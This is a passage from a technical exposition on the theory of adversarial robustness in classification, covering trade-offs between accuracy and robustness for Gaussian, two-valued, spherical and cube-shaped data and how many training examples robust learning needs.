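for ε much smaller than s, or about e^(sε) when ε is also small compared with 1. A budget of c/s multiplies the error by about e^c.

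At s = 5 the label-erasing budget is 5, and the errors on the way there are as follows.

| ℓ2 budget | Optimal robust error | Multiple of the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000029 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.00000079 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.000032 | 110 |
| 2.5 | 0.0062 | 22,000 |
| 4 | 0.159 | 550,000 |

Whether a budget of 1 is harmless depends on how we measure the loss of accuracy. It raises the error rate by only three in a hundred thousand, but it makes errors 110 times as frequent. As s grows, the additive increase vanishes for any budget ε that leaves s − ε growing without limit, even 90% of the label-erasing budget. If the error rate may rise only by a constant factor, the budget can be at most on the order of 1/s, which shrinks as the classes move apart.

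The gap widens when new features are as informative as the old ones. If every feature has mean 0.1, then s = 10 at d = 10,000. An ℓ∞ adversary must move each feature by 0.1 to erase the label, however many features there are. But moving each feature by 0.001 multiplies the error by 2.7, and with 100 times as many features, a move of 0.00001 has the same effect.

### Which features a robust classifier keeps

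When features differ in strength, the choice of norm determines which ones the adversary can attack within its budget. For example, suppose three features have means 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, each with noise of standard deviation 1. The best attack with a budget of 0.5 leaves the following means, which are also the weights of the most robust classifier.

| Attack | Means left after the attack | Optimal robust error |
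|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.161 |
| ℓ1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.261 |
| ℓ2 | 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.312 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.382 |

Under an ℓ1 attack, all features share one budget. The adversary gains most by reducing the largest mean, so it cuts the strong features down to a common level, and the robust classifier caps their weights. Sparse attacks have a similar but stronger effect, and may force the classifier to discard strong features altogether. An ℓ2 attack shrinks all the means in proportion. An ℓ∞ attack can change each feature by up to ε, regardless of how much it changes the others. As Bhagoji and colleagues show, the adversary lowers every mean by ε, or to zero if it was smaller than ε. The robust classifier then subtracts ε from each weight and drops the weak features.

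In the previous section's example, one feature holds half of the squared signal and very many weak features share the rest. When the adversary could overwrite a single feature, the best classifier ignored the strong one and had an error of 0.240. Now suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with mean 0.00707, and the adversary can move every feature by that amount. This wipes out all the weak features but only lowers the strong feature's mean from 0.707 to 0.700. The best classifier now uses the strong feature alone and has an error of 0.242. The two attacks do almost the same damage, but the classifier that resists one is useless against the other.

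The first small part of the attack budget does most of the harm. Moving each feature by 0.007 lowers the signal from 1 to 0.7, because 10,000 features each lose a little. Moving each feature another 0.007 lowers it only to 0.693, because just one feature is left to attack.

In this example, the weights that are best without an attack give an error of 0.159 on unaltered inputs, but their robust error is 1/2 at a budget of 0.014. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has an error of 0.240 without an attack and 0.244 at that budget. Dohmatob warns against confusing the optimal robust error with the robust error of the classifier that is best without an attack. In his example of two normal classes with equal variance on a line, these errors differ only at budgets beyond the label-erasing one. In the present example, which has many unequal features, the difference is already large at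 a fiftieth of the label-erasing budget.

Bhagoji and colleagues trace the conflict to a mismatch between the shape of the noise and the shape of the permitted changes. If the two match, the best classifier is the same for every budget. An ℓ2 budget matches noise that is equally strong in all directions, which is why the ℓ2 row of the table keeps the proportions of the original means. With unequal noise, even an ℓ2 attack creates this conflict. Suppose one feature has mean 0.1 and noise 0.14, and another has mean 7.07 and noise 10. They are equally informative, and together they give an error of 0.159. An ℓ2 budget of 0.1 almost erases the first feature and hardly affects the second, so the best classifier nearly ignores the first feature and has an error of about 0.240.

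### When one class is more common

Everything above assumed that the two labels are equally likely. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, drop this assumption for ℓ2 attacks. Let π be the probability of label +1 and let q = log((1 − π)/π), which is positive when class +1 is the rarer one. If the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction and ε is less than s, the length of μ, an optimal robust classifier answers +1 when the component of x along μ exceeds

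q / (2(s − ε)).

Its robust error is the ordinary Bayes error for a pair of classes with the same proportions and a signal of length s − ε. When the classes are equally common, q is zero and the threshold stays at zero at every budget, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If one class is more common, the threshold moves as the budget grows, and no classifier can minimise both the ordinary and the robust error.

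Their example has s = 1, ε = 0.5 and π = 0.2. The best threshold without an adversary is 0.69, and the most robust threshold is 1.39. The error rates follow from the formula.

| Threshold | Standard error | Robust error | Unaltered +1 inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.112 | 0.208 | 38% |
| 1.39 | 0.137 | 0.186 | 65% |

A rule that always answers −1 has an error of 0.200 with or without an adversary. Under attack, the ordinary classifier does worse than this rule, and the robust classifier does only slightly better, largely by sacrificing accuracy on the rare class. It misclassifies 81% of the +1 inputs under attack. Anyone using a robust classifier to detect something rare, such as fraud, should probably check the error on the rare class under attack before the overall error.

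Using a more complicated classifier does not avoid the trade-off. Dobriban and colleagues show that for any classifier there is a threshold rule along μ whose standard error and robust error are both at least as low. The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, by which a half-space gains the least probability, among all regions with the same probability under a normal distribution, when it expands by ε in every direction. They replace the region where the classifier answers −1 with a half-space that has the same probability under class +1, and the region where it answers +1 with a half-space that has the same probability under class −1. The adversary can then push no more inputs to a wrong answer than before. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two distributions, implies that the two half-spaces together cover the whole space, and trimming their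 overlap leaves a threshold rule. In the example, thresholds between 0.69 and 1.39 therefore give every efficient combination of the two errors.

They also argue that classifiers with nearly optimal robust error must be nearly linear, and prove an inequality in support of this for inputs with one feature. The inequality implies that a classifier is nearly linear if its robust error is close to the Bayes error. But at a fixed positive budget, even the best robust classifier's robust error isn't close to the Bayes error, so the inequality doesn't show that this classifier is nearly linear.

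With three classes, the best classifier can change abruptly as the class proportions change. Suppose the classes have means −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and the outer two are equally common. Without an adversary, the best classifier assigns an interval to the middle class once that class makes up more than 23% of the inputs, and the interval widens gradually from nothing. An adversary that can move each input by up to ε can push any point out of an interval narrower than 2ε, so such an interval protects no inputs. The classifier would do better to give that space to the outer classes. At ε = 0.4, by the formulas of Dobriban and colleagues, the best interval jumps from nothing to a width of 4.7 when the middle class reaches about 42% of the inputs. They prove that this choice is best among classifiers that cut the line into three intervals in order. It is still a conjecture, in general, that no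 other kind of classifier does better.

### When a change alters the true label

A large enough change may alter the correct answer, and one may object that the classifier should then change its answer too.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, make this objection precise. They assume that the probability of each label depends on a target score w\*·x, where w\* is a fixed vector of true weights. An attack is *consistent* if it changes the classifier's answer without changing the target score. Because the score is linear, the change to the input must be perpendicular to w\*.

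In the Gaussian mixture with equal classes, the probability of label +1 given x is 1/(1 + e^(−2μ·x)), so μ corresponds to w\*. The classifier that is best without an adversary predicts the sign of the same score, μ·x. Changing its prediction requires changing the target score, so no consistent attack on it exists at any budget. Every error the adversary forced on this classifier therefore came from an inconsistent attack. For example, moving the score from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the probability of label +1 from 73% to 27%.

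The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat the label-erasing budget as a failure of the classifier. It is weaker when the label depends on where the input came from rather than what it contains. For example, a spam email is still spam after its sender disguises it, even if most emails with that wording are harmless.

Excluding inconsistent attacks can also reverse the ranking of classifiers. In the example with one strong and 10,000 weak features, the classifier that uses only the strong feature was the most robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.00707. A consistent adversary can lower the strong feature by the full budget and restore the target score by raising each weak feature by a hundredth of that amount. The strong-feature classifier still has an error of 0.242, but the error of the ordinary best classifier falls back to 0.159.

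Consistent attacks matter for classifiers whose weights differ from the true ones, which includes nearly every classifier that learns from examples. Let θ be the angle between the classifier's weights and w\*. A perpendicular change of length ε can move the classifier's score by at most ε·sin θ times the length of its weight vector. For inputs drawn from N(0, I), the probability that a consistent ℓ2 attack exists is therefore

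1 − 2Φ̄(ε·sin θ).

At ε = 1, an adversary restricted to consistent attacks can change the answer on 61% of inputs when cos θ, the correlation between the two sets of weights, is 0.5. This falls to 34% at a correlation of 0.9 and 11% at 0.99. Without the restriction, the adversary can change the answer on 68% of inputs. If the sign of the target score fully determines the label, the robust error under consistent attacks with budget ε equals the ordinary robust error with budget ε·sin θ.

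Vilucchio and colleagues scale their inputs to a length of about 1, whereas the inputs above have length √d. In their units, the budget at which an ℓp attack has a partial effect is of order d^(1/p − 1). Multiplying by √d gives d^(1/p − 1/2), the same scaling as the label-erasing budget. For ℓ2 attacks on a trained classifier, they find that flipping half the labels takes a budget of about d^(−1/2), or 1% of the input's length at d = 10,000. So requiring the true score to stay fixed weakens the attack by a factor that depends on θ but does not change how the budget grows with d.

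If the budget is instead a fixed share of the input's length, imperfect weights become a serious weakness in high dimension. With a correlation of 0.99 and an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the length, a consistent attack exists for 84% of inputs at d = 10,000 and nearly all inputs at d = 1,000,000.

Vilucchio and colleagues also study classifiers with more parameters than the problem needs. In their model, the label depends on d hidden variables, the classifier receives p noisy features derived from them, and the adversary alters the hidden variables. Over the range they plot, increasing p lowers the consistent robust error but slightly raises the share of inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack but wrong under a consistent one. They prove that both trends reverse for extremely large p. A small trained neural network showed the same general pattern on data from this model. Whether extra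 parameters make a classifier more vulnerable in this model therefore depends on the measure used and the size of p.

Their definition deliberately excludes some attacks that preserve the label. For example, if labels follow the sign of the target score, an attack that lowers the score from 3 to 1 preserves the label but does not count as consistent. The consistent robust error is therefore a lower bound on the error that label-preserving attacks can cause, and the ordinary robust error is an upper bound. The two bounds are close when the classifier's weights are nearly perpendicular to the true weights, and far apart when the classifier is good.

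## Classes separated by a gap, and classes spread over a sphere or cube

Gaussian classes overlap everywhere, so even the smallest attack raises the optimal error. For some other kinds of data, a classifier can tolerate a fixed attack budget regardless of the number of features, because there is enough empty space between possible inputs.

### Features with only two values

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) studies inputs whose features are all +1 or −1. In the simplest version of the model, each feature independently equals the label y with probability 1/2 + t, and −y otherwise. Without an adversary, the best classifier takes a majority vote of the features. If t = 1/(2√d), its error tends to 0.159 as d grows. At d = 10,000, each feature agrees with the label 50.5% of the time.

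If the adversary can move every feature by up to ε, where ε < 1, each feature keeps its sign, so the classifier can round it back to its original value of +1 or −1 and take the vote as before. The optimal robust error therefore equals the optimal standard error for every d. At ε = 1 the adversary can set every feature to 0 whatever the label, and the error jumps to 1/2.

Gaussian features with the same means as the two-valued features and almost the same variance give the same limiting standard error, but at d = 10,000 an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 lets an attacker remove all information about the label from them. A Gaussian feature can take any value, so moving it by 0.01 gives another ordinary input, whereas moving a two-valued feature by 0.01 gives a value that never occurs in unaltered data. The gap that protects the classifier is therefore between possible inputs. The two classes overlap completely,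 since every string of +1s and −1s can occur in both.

The feature values don't have to be exact. Suppose each feature carries Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. At d = 10,000, correct votes outnumber incorrect ones by about 100 on average, and the adversary can cancel this lead by pushing about 1% of the correct features across zero. This lowers the label-erasing budget from 1 to about 0.77, the shift needed to move those features. The budget keeps falling very slowly as d grows.

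Rounding does not protect against overwritten features, so a sparse attack still erases the label with about 0.5√d changes. The pairing argument also gives the threshold for ℓ2 attacks, which Shaeiri and colleagues do not work out for this model. Two inputs that differ in m features are 2√m apart, so an ℓ2 adversary with budget ε can move both to their midpoint if m is at most ε². The best coupling of the two classes gives pairs that differ in about √d features. The adversary therefore needs a budget of about d^(1/4) to erase the label, which is 10 at d = 10,000, compared with 1 for Gaussian features.

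For features that are 0 or 1, such as black and white pixels, the ℓ∞ limit is 0.5. At that budget an adversary can turn every image the same uniform grey. Shaeiri and colleagues nevertheless trained a network that seemed to classify 80% of handwritten digits correctly at this budget. Stronger attacks cut its accuracy to between 14% and 20%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

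### A gap between the classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove that if any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has zero robust error at every budget ε below r. The theorem holds for every kind of distance.

The classifier measures the distance from the altered input x′ to the closest possible input of each class, and chooses the class with the smallest distance. Suppose the original input x came from class A. Then x′ is within ε of class A, because x itself belongs to it. By the triangle inequality, x′ is at least 2r − ε from every other class, as x would otherwise be less than 2r from that class. Since ε is below r, 2r − ε is larger than ε, and the classifier chooses A. (The theorem as published includes the budget r itself, but there the adversary can move two inputs that are exactly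 2r apart to their midpoint.)

The proof does not depend on the number of features, and it also works when distance means the number of features in which two inputs differ. If inputs from different classes always differ in at least 2k + 1 features, a classifier can still label every input correctly after an adversary overwrites k of them. Error-correcting codes rely on the same fact.

Yang and colleagues also show that the classifier's scores, which are these distances divided by r, change by at most 1/r per unit of distance. A robust classifier can therefore use scores that vary gradually, which matters if a neural network has to compute them. In several standard datasets, images from different classes are further apart than twice the usual attack budgets, so Yang and colleagues argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict there. But the classifier in the proof depends on every possible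 input of each class, and a list of examples can be a poor substitute.

### Two concentric spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) constructs a dataset whose two classes lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, leaving a gap between them. In any dimension, the optimal robust error is 0 for changes shorter than 0.15, because a classifier can check whether the length of x exceeds 1.15. It jumps to 1/2 at exactly 0.15, because the adversary can then move each inner point and the outer point directly above it to the same place.

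Nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training example, fails on this problem. In high dimension, two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, but a random outer point and a random inner point are only about 1.64 apart. The closest training example to an outer point is therefore almost always an inner one. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes this failure and a method that avoids it by linking points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, the typical distance between two inner points. The inner points form one large cluster, while the outer points stay isolated.

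Gilmer and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. They then searched for errors with an attack confined to the sphere where it started, so the true label could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

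### Concentration of measure

A network can misclassify only a tiny fraction of a high-dimensional sphere and still have an error near almost every input because of how the sphere's area is distributed. On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.045 when d = 500. Nearly all of the sphere's area therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction we call "up".

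Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, and all its errors are in a cap around the pole. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly normal with standard deviation 0.045. A normal variable exceeds its mean by 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the cap starts at a height of about 0.10. A typical input is near the equator, so it is about 0.10 from an error.

No other arrangement puts the errors farther away on average. This is an isoperimetric inequality, related to the fact that a ball has the smallest surface area for its volume. The average distance to an error is therefore at most about z/√d, where Φ̄(z) equals the error rate.

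| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest average distance, d = 500 | d = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| One in a million | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| One in a billion | 0.27 | 0.027 |

In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that fills at least half of the space. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. According to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), earlier researchers used it to show that if one divides a sphere, ball or cube into a few parts of non-negligible size, most points lie close to a part other than their own.

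For the concentric spheres, the theorem limits only classifiers that make errors on unaltered inputs. A classifier that errs on 1% of the inner sphere must have a robust error there of at least about 50% at a budget of 0.10, and 85% at 0.15. The optimal robust error is still zero at every budget below 0.15, but getting close enough to that optimum becomes harder as the dimension d grows. To keep errors 0.15 away from a typical input, a classifier can err on at most about 0.04% of the inner sphere at d = 500, and on a fraction smaller than 10⁻²⁴⁰ at d = 50,000.

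Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a network can learn to solve this problem perfectly. They trained one that squares its hidden values, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 adjustable coefficients. It makes no errors if every coefficient is between 1/1.69 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all the coefficients were in that range and no adversarial examples remained. After training on only a million points, more than 300 coefficients were outside it, yet the estimated error rate was at most about 10⁻¹¹. A typical input averages over all 500 coefficients, so their errors cancel, but an adversary can push the input in the directions where the coefficients are worst.

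Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, describe the spheres as a case where even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples. This is wrong at small attack budgets, where the perfect network has none.

Gilmer and colleagues are cautious about extending their bound to images. For handwritten digits, they constructed a set that contains 1% of the images but is at an average distance of 6.59 from an image. An ordinary trained network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Errors can be much further away than that network's were because digits vary much more in some directions than in others.

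### Classes with bounded density

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a limit that applies even to classifiers that make no errors on unaltered inputs. They assume instead that no class is too dense anywhere. Let V be the highest density of a class on the unit sphere, as a multiple of the density it would have if it were spread evenly over the whole sphere. Suppose a classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to this class. Then, with probability at least

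1 − V·√(π/8)·e^(−(d−1)ε²/2),

a random input of the class is misclassified or lies within ε, measured along the surface, of a point with a different label.

The proof needs only concentration of measure. The points with other labels cover at least half of the sphere, so almost the whole sphere lies within ε of them. The remaining safe area is tiny, and because the class's density is at most V times the uniform density, only a small share of its inputs can fall there.

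Suppose one class is spread evenly over the northern half of the sphere and the other over the southern half. The sign of one coordinate separates them perfectly. Here V = 2, and with d = 500 and ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.897. Every classifier assigns no more than half of the sphere to at least one of the classes, so it fails on at least 89.7% of that class, and the optimal robust error is at least 0.448. With 100 times as many features, a budget of 0.01 gives the same bound.

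Assuming a bound on the density rules out a gap. If two classes on the sphere were 0.3 apart, a good classifier would have no robust error at budgets just below 0.15. For the theorem to hold, V would then have to be at least about 440 for one of the classes at d = 500, and more than 10²⁴⁰ at d = 50,000. So if V stays bounded as features are added, the gap has to shrink. The corresponding limit for solid regions of space does not apply to the concentric spheres, because a spherical surface has no volume, which makes the density of each class infinite. The same is true of inputs with two-valued features.

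Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube instead of a sphere. If U is the highest density of a class relative to an even spread over the cube, the corresponding probability for ℓ2 attacks is at least

1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct.) For a class spread over half of the cube, U = 2, and at ε = 1 the bound is 98.6% whatever the number of dimensions. Two random points in a cube with 10,000 dimensions are about 41 apart, so a change of length 1 is small by comparison.

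For ℓ1 attacks the budget is of order √d, as in the Gaussian case. But the ℓ∞ budget does not have to shrink as 1/√d on the cube. If the label depends only on whether the first pixel is brighter than 1/2, an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.1 can change the answer on only 20% of inputs, however many other pixels there are. Because the classes touch, any positive budget still causes some loss of accuracy.

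For sparse attacks on the cube, Shafahi and colleagues prove that the probability is at least

1 − 2U·e^(−k²/d).

With U = 2, overwriting 2√d pixels (200 out of 10,000) is enough to defeat the classifier on 93% of the class. The threshold is also of order √d for weak Gaussian features, but there the reason is that the features contain little evidence. Here the attack works even if the classes are perfectly distinguishable, because almost every point in a cube can be moved into any region that fills half of it by overwriting about √d pixels.

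Shafahi and colleagues also consider a classifier that can answer "don't know". It could assign class labels to only a small part of the cube, which avoids the theorem's conclusion about wrong labels. An adversary could still easily push inputs into the "don't know" region, so this option would help only where refusing to answer is much less harmful than a mistake.

### Data confined to small regions

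Natural images fill very little of the cube because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) argue that robust classifiers may exist for natural images for this reason. They prove one necessary condition for robustness and one sufficient condition.

The necessary condition applies to data in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. If a classifier has a robust error of at most δ at an ℓ2 budget of ε, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its inputs in a set whose volume is at most e^(−dε) times the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. This is because inputs that remain correctly classified under attack must lie at least ε from the boundary of their region, and in high dimension almost all of a region's volume is near its boundary. For example, a 500-dimensional ball loses all but about 10⁻²³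 of its volume when its radius shrinks by 10%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call a class with this property *localised*. Pal and colleagues call it concentrated, which is easily confused with concentration of measure.

This condition is weaker than it sounds. Pal and colleagues assume that all data lie at least ε from the surface of the ball, and any set that does so has at most e^(−dε) times the ball's volume. Even a class spread evenly over the whole permitted region is therefore close to meeting the condition, so we learn little about whether a robust classifier exists for a class by finding that it is localised.

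The sufficient condition is stricter. Each class must have its own set, with at most a small share δ of the class's inputs outside it and at most a small share γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + γ. This result extends the separation theorem by allowing a few exceptions.

Their main example has no gap between the classes. One class surrounds the north pole of a sphere, and the distances of its points from the pole are evenly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class grows without limit near the pole, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information.

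Pal and colleagues put the decision boundary at the edge of the first class. At a budget of 0.01, this classifier fails on the tenth of that class nearest the edge, which gives a robust error of 5%. A boundary further from the pole does much better, because nearly all of the second class is near the equator. At d = 500, a boundary at a distance of 0.7 from the pole keeps the robust error below one in a billion at a budget of 0.6. The attack size a classifier can tolerate depends on the distance between the regions where most inputs lie, and the few inputs in between have little effect.

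Pal and colleagues emphasise that their results do not contradict the earlier theorems, which hold for data that are spread out enough. They also do not provide a general way to find the robust classifier.

### More pixels in the same pictures

Changing only the number of pixels in the same pictures can separate the effect of dimension from the effect of the data. Shafahi and colleagues replace each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels and prove that an ℓ2 budget of bε on the enlarged images is equivalent to a budget of ε on the originals. The classifier can average each block, which shrinks the length of any change by a factor of at least b. So if each side of an image is 6.25 times as long, the tolerated ℓ2 budget is also 6.25 times as large, and the tolerated change per pixel stays the same.

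Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran tests on real high-resolution images, which contain new detail. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 kinds of food, and pictures from ten image generators, for which the task was to identify the generator. They reduced every image to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, d ranges from 12,288 to 480,000. For each collection and size, they trained 16 classifiers, combining four network designs with four levels of defence: none, image compression, noise removal and adversarial training. They then used an ℓ2 attack to search for the smallest change that would fool each classifier.

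The table below gives the change needed to fool the most robust of the 16 classifiers on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Both measures in the table follow from the mean squared changes reported in the paper.

| Images | Change per colour value, 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Length of the whole change, 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
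| Generated | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension increases, which is true when the attack is measured by the change per colour value. Its Euclidean length, however, grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.6 from the lowest resolution to the highest in all three collections. That is more than for classes spread over a cube, where the length stays fixed, but much less than the factor of 6.25 for duplicated pixels.

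These numbers are measurements of trained networks, so we can't infer from them how the optimal robust error changes. Part of the decline may come from the adversarial training, in which the attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had a Euclidean length of 0.01, as is usual for ℓ2 attacks, the networks never trained on a change longer than 2, which is a much smaller change per pixel in a large image than in a small one.

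The same study measured localisation by fitting a box around each class. For the seed images, the geometric mean of the box's sides fell from 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels to 0.054 at 96 × 96. Boxes this small imply densities so high that the bound for the cube is useless. But a box around all the seed images together also narrowed, from 0.65 to 0.10, so most of the localisation is common to every class and does not help separate them. The estimates also depend on flipped, rotated and cropped copies of a few hundred original images per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry, the data or the networks cause the vulnerability they observed.

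They also studied *targeted* attacks, in which the adversary must produce a particular wrong label. They prove that if the densities are bounded and the classifier gives every class at least a fixed share s of the cube, reaching a chosen class adds at most about √(ln(1/s)/π) to the ℓ2 distance that guarantees success. This is because expanding the target region by that much is enough to make it fill half of the cube. With ten equal regions, the added distance is 0.86 in any dimension. It becomes negligible if the allowed perturbation grows as √d, as it does when the change per pixel is fixed.

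The image classes violate the density assumption, so the theorem does not apply to them, and the experiments only partly agree with it. Averaged over target classes, a targeted attack needed 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one, which makes the change about 1.5 to 2 times as long. From the lowest resolution to the highest, the squared-change ratio fell from 3.8 to 2.3 for seeds and from 3.6 to 2.6 for food, but rose from 3.5 to 3.9 for generated images.

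## When the classifier must be learned from examples

The limits so far assume that the classifier's designer knows how both classes are distributed. A learner has only n training examples, each an input with its true label. In the work below, the adversary alters only inputs that arrive after training.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two Gaussian classes with an unknown mean vector θ of length √d, so a typical feature has a mean of magnitude about 1. The noise in each feature has standard deviation σ = c·d^(1/4) for a small constant c. Unlike the weak features considered earlier, these features give more total evidence as d grows, so the error of a classifier that knows θ tends to zero.

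A single example is enough for a standard error below 1%. The learner multiplies the training input by its label and uses the result as weights. These weights are θ plus noise. The noise is much longer than θ, but it has little effect on the score of a new input because its direction is random. That score has a mean of about d and a standard deviation of about σ²√d, so the error is about Φ̄(1/c²).

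An ℓ∞ adversary can exploit the noise in the weights by moving every feature by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 0.8εσd, which is more than the mean score if 0.8εσ exceeds 1. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the learner needs more than about 0.64ε²σ² examples, which is of order ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times ε²√d examples is enough for a robust error of 1% at budgets up to 1/4. Below a budget of ¼d^(−1/4), one example is enough.

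The table shows approximate values calculated here for ε = 0.25 and c = 0.6, with every feature mean equal to 1 or −1.

| Features | Standard error, one example | Robust error, one example | Examples for a robust error below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 72% | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | nearly 100% | 23 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.3% | nearly 100% | 172 |

With known means, the optimal robust error at this budget is below 10⁻³⁵ even in the first row.

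### Why no learning algorithm can avoid this

Schmidt and colleagues also prove that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 1/2, however complex the algorithm is and even if it produces a nonlinear classifier. The expectation is over a random θ with independent N(0, 1) coordinates.

The adversary in the proof uses one fixed shift per class. After training, the best estimate of θ, written m, is n/(n + σ²) times the average of the examples after each is multiplied by its label. Given only the training data, a new input of class +1 is normally distributed with mean m, and one of class −1 is normally distributed with mean −m and the same covariance. If no coordinate of m exceeds ε in size, the adversary can subtract m from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution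 given the training data, so the learner can do no better than a coin toss.

Each coordinate of m has standard deviation √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. The attack therefore works while n is below about ε²σ²/(2 log d). By this argument, every learner has an expected robust error above 0.499 with 100,000,000 features and five examples. With 10,000 features, the bound does not apply even for a single example.

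The adversary uses only the training data, never the true θ. But the bound averages over all directions of θ, so a learner with good prior information about θ can beat it. Schmidt and colleagues suggest building more such information into image classifiers. Unlabelled inputs can also help, according to later work that Dan and colleagues cite. A classifier trained on one labelled example can label new inputs with few mistakes, and these inputs then help estimate θ.

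### A budget can be tolerable but out of reach

The same argument shows what limited data do to the weak-feature problem, where the signal has length 1 and the optimal standard error is 0.159. Suppose that the mean vector points in a random direction. For large d, the estimate m then has a length of about √(n/(n + d)), and a calculation made here gives the lowest expected robust error under an ℓ2 attack as

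Φ̄(√(n/(n + d)) − ε),

or 1/2 if ε is the larger of the two terms. The adversary achieves this by shifting each class a distance ε towards the other along m, and the learner achieves it by using m as weights.

| Examples per feature | Label-erasing ℓ2 budget | Standard error | Robust error at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.382 | 0.479 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.240 | 0.324 |
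| 10 | 0.95 | 0.170 | 0.241 |
| Known distribution | 1 | 0.159 | 0.227 |

With 10,000 features and 100 examples, an adversary with a budget of 0.25 can erase the label for every learner. Erasing it for someone who knows the distribution takes four times that budget. But 100 examples are of little use here even without an adversary. In this problem, standard and robust learning both need a number of examples proportional to the number of features, d. Schmidt and colleagues found that robust learning can need far more examples than standard learning, but a difference that large requires a signal that grows with d, so that one example is enough for standard accuracy.

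### Two-valued features and images

The second model of Schmidt and colleagues has the two-valued features of the previous section, but the learner does not know which sign of each feature is more common in which class. The more common sign has probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). One training example is again enough to learn a classifier with 1% error on unperturbed inputs.

Suppose d = 10,000 and τ = 0.08, and the learner uses a single example as its weights. The resulting classifier mislabels about 0.5% of unperturbed inputs. Two inputs from the same class agree in slightly more than half of their features, so each feature contributes an average of 4τ², or 0.026, to the score. An ℓ∞ change of that size reduces the classifier's accuracy to chance. If a linear classifier knew every sign, each feature would contribute an average of 2τ, and the classifier would withstand changes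 up to 0.16. Lecture notes from MIT compare learning these signs to telling a slightly biased coin from a fair one. That takes on the order of 1/τ² tosses, which corresponds to on the order of √d examples.

This obstacle affects only linear classifiers. Rounding undoes the attack as before, so one example is enough to keep the robust error below 1% for every budget below 1. Two problems can therefore need the same small number of examples for accuracy but very different numbers for robustness.

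Experiments on images partly agree with the theory. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of three image collections, and needed many more examples to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. Rounding pixels greatly reduced the number needed for handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white. The longer version of *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that rounding made no noticeable difference for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Under attack, their CIFAR-10 network labelled nearly all training images correctly, but only 47% of new images. Without an attack, it labelled 87% of new images correctly. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the low accuracy on new images under attack to too few training examples. High accuracy on the training images doesn't prove this, because a network can memorise them even if no classifier is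 robust on new ones.

### How fast the excess error falls

Dan and colleagues ask how close a learner can get to the optimal robust error when n is large. They measure the difficulty of a Gaussian problem by its adversarial signal-to-noise ratio,

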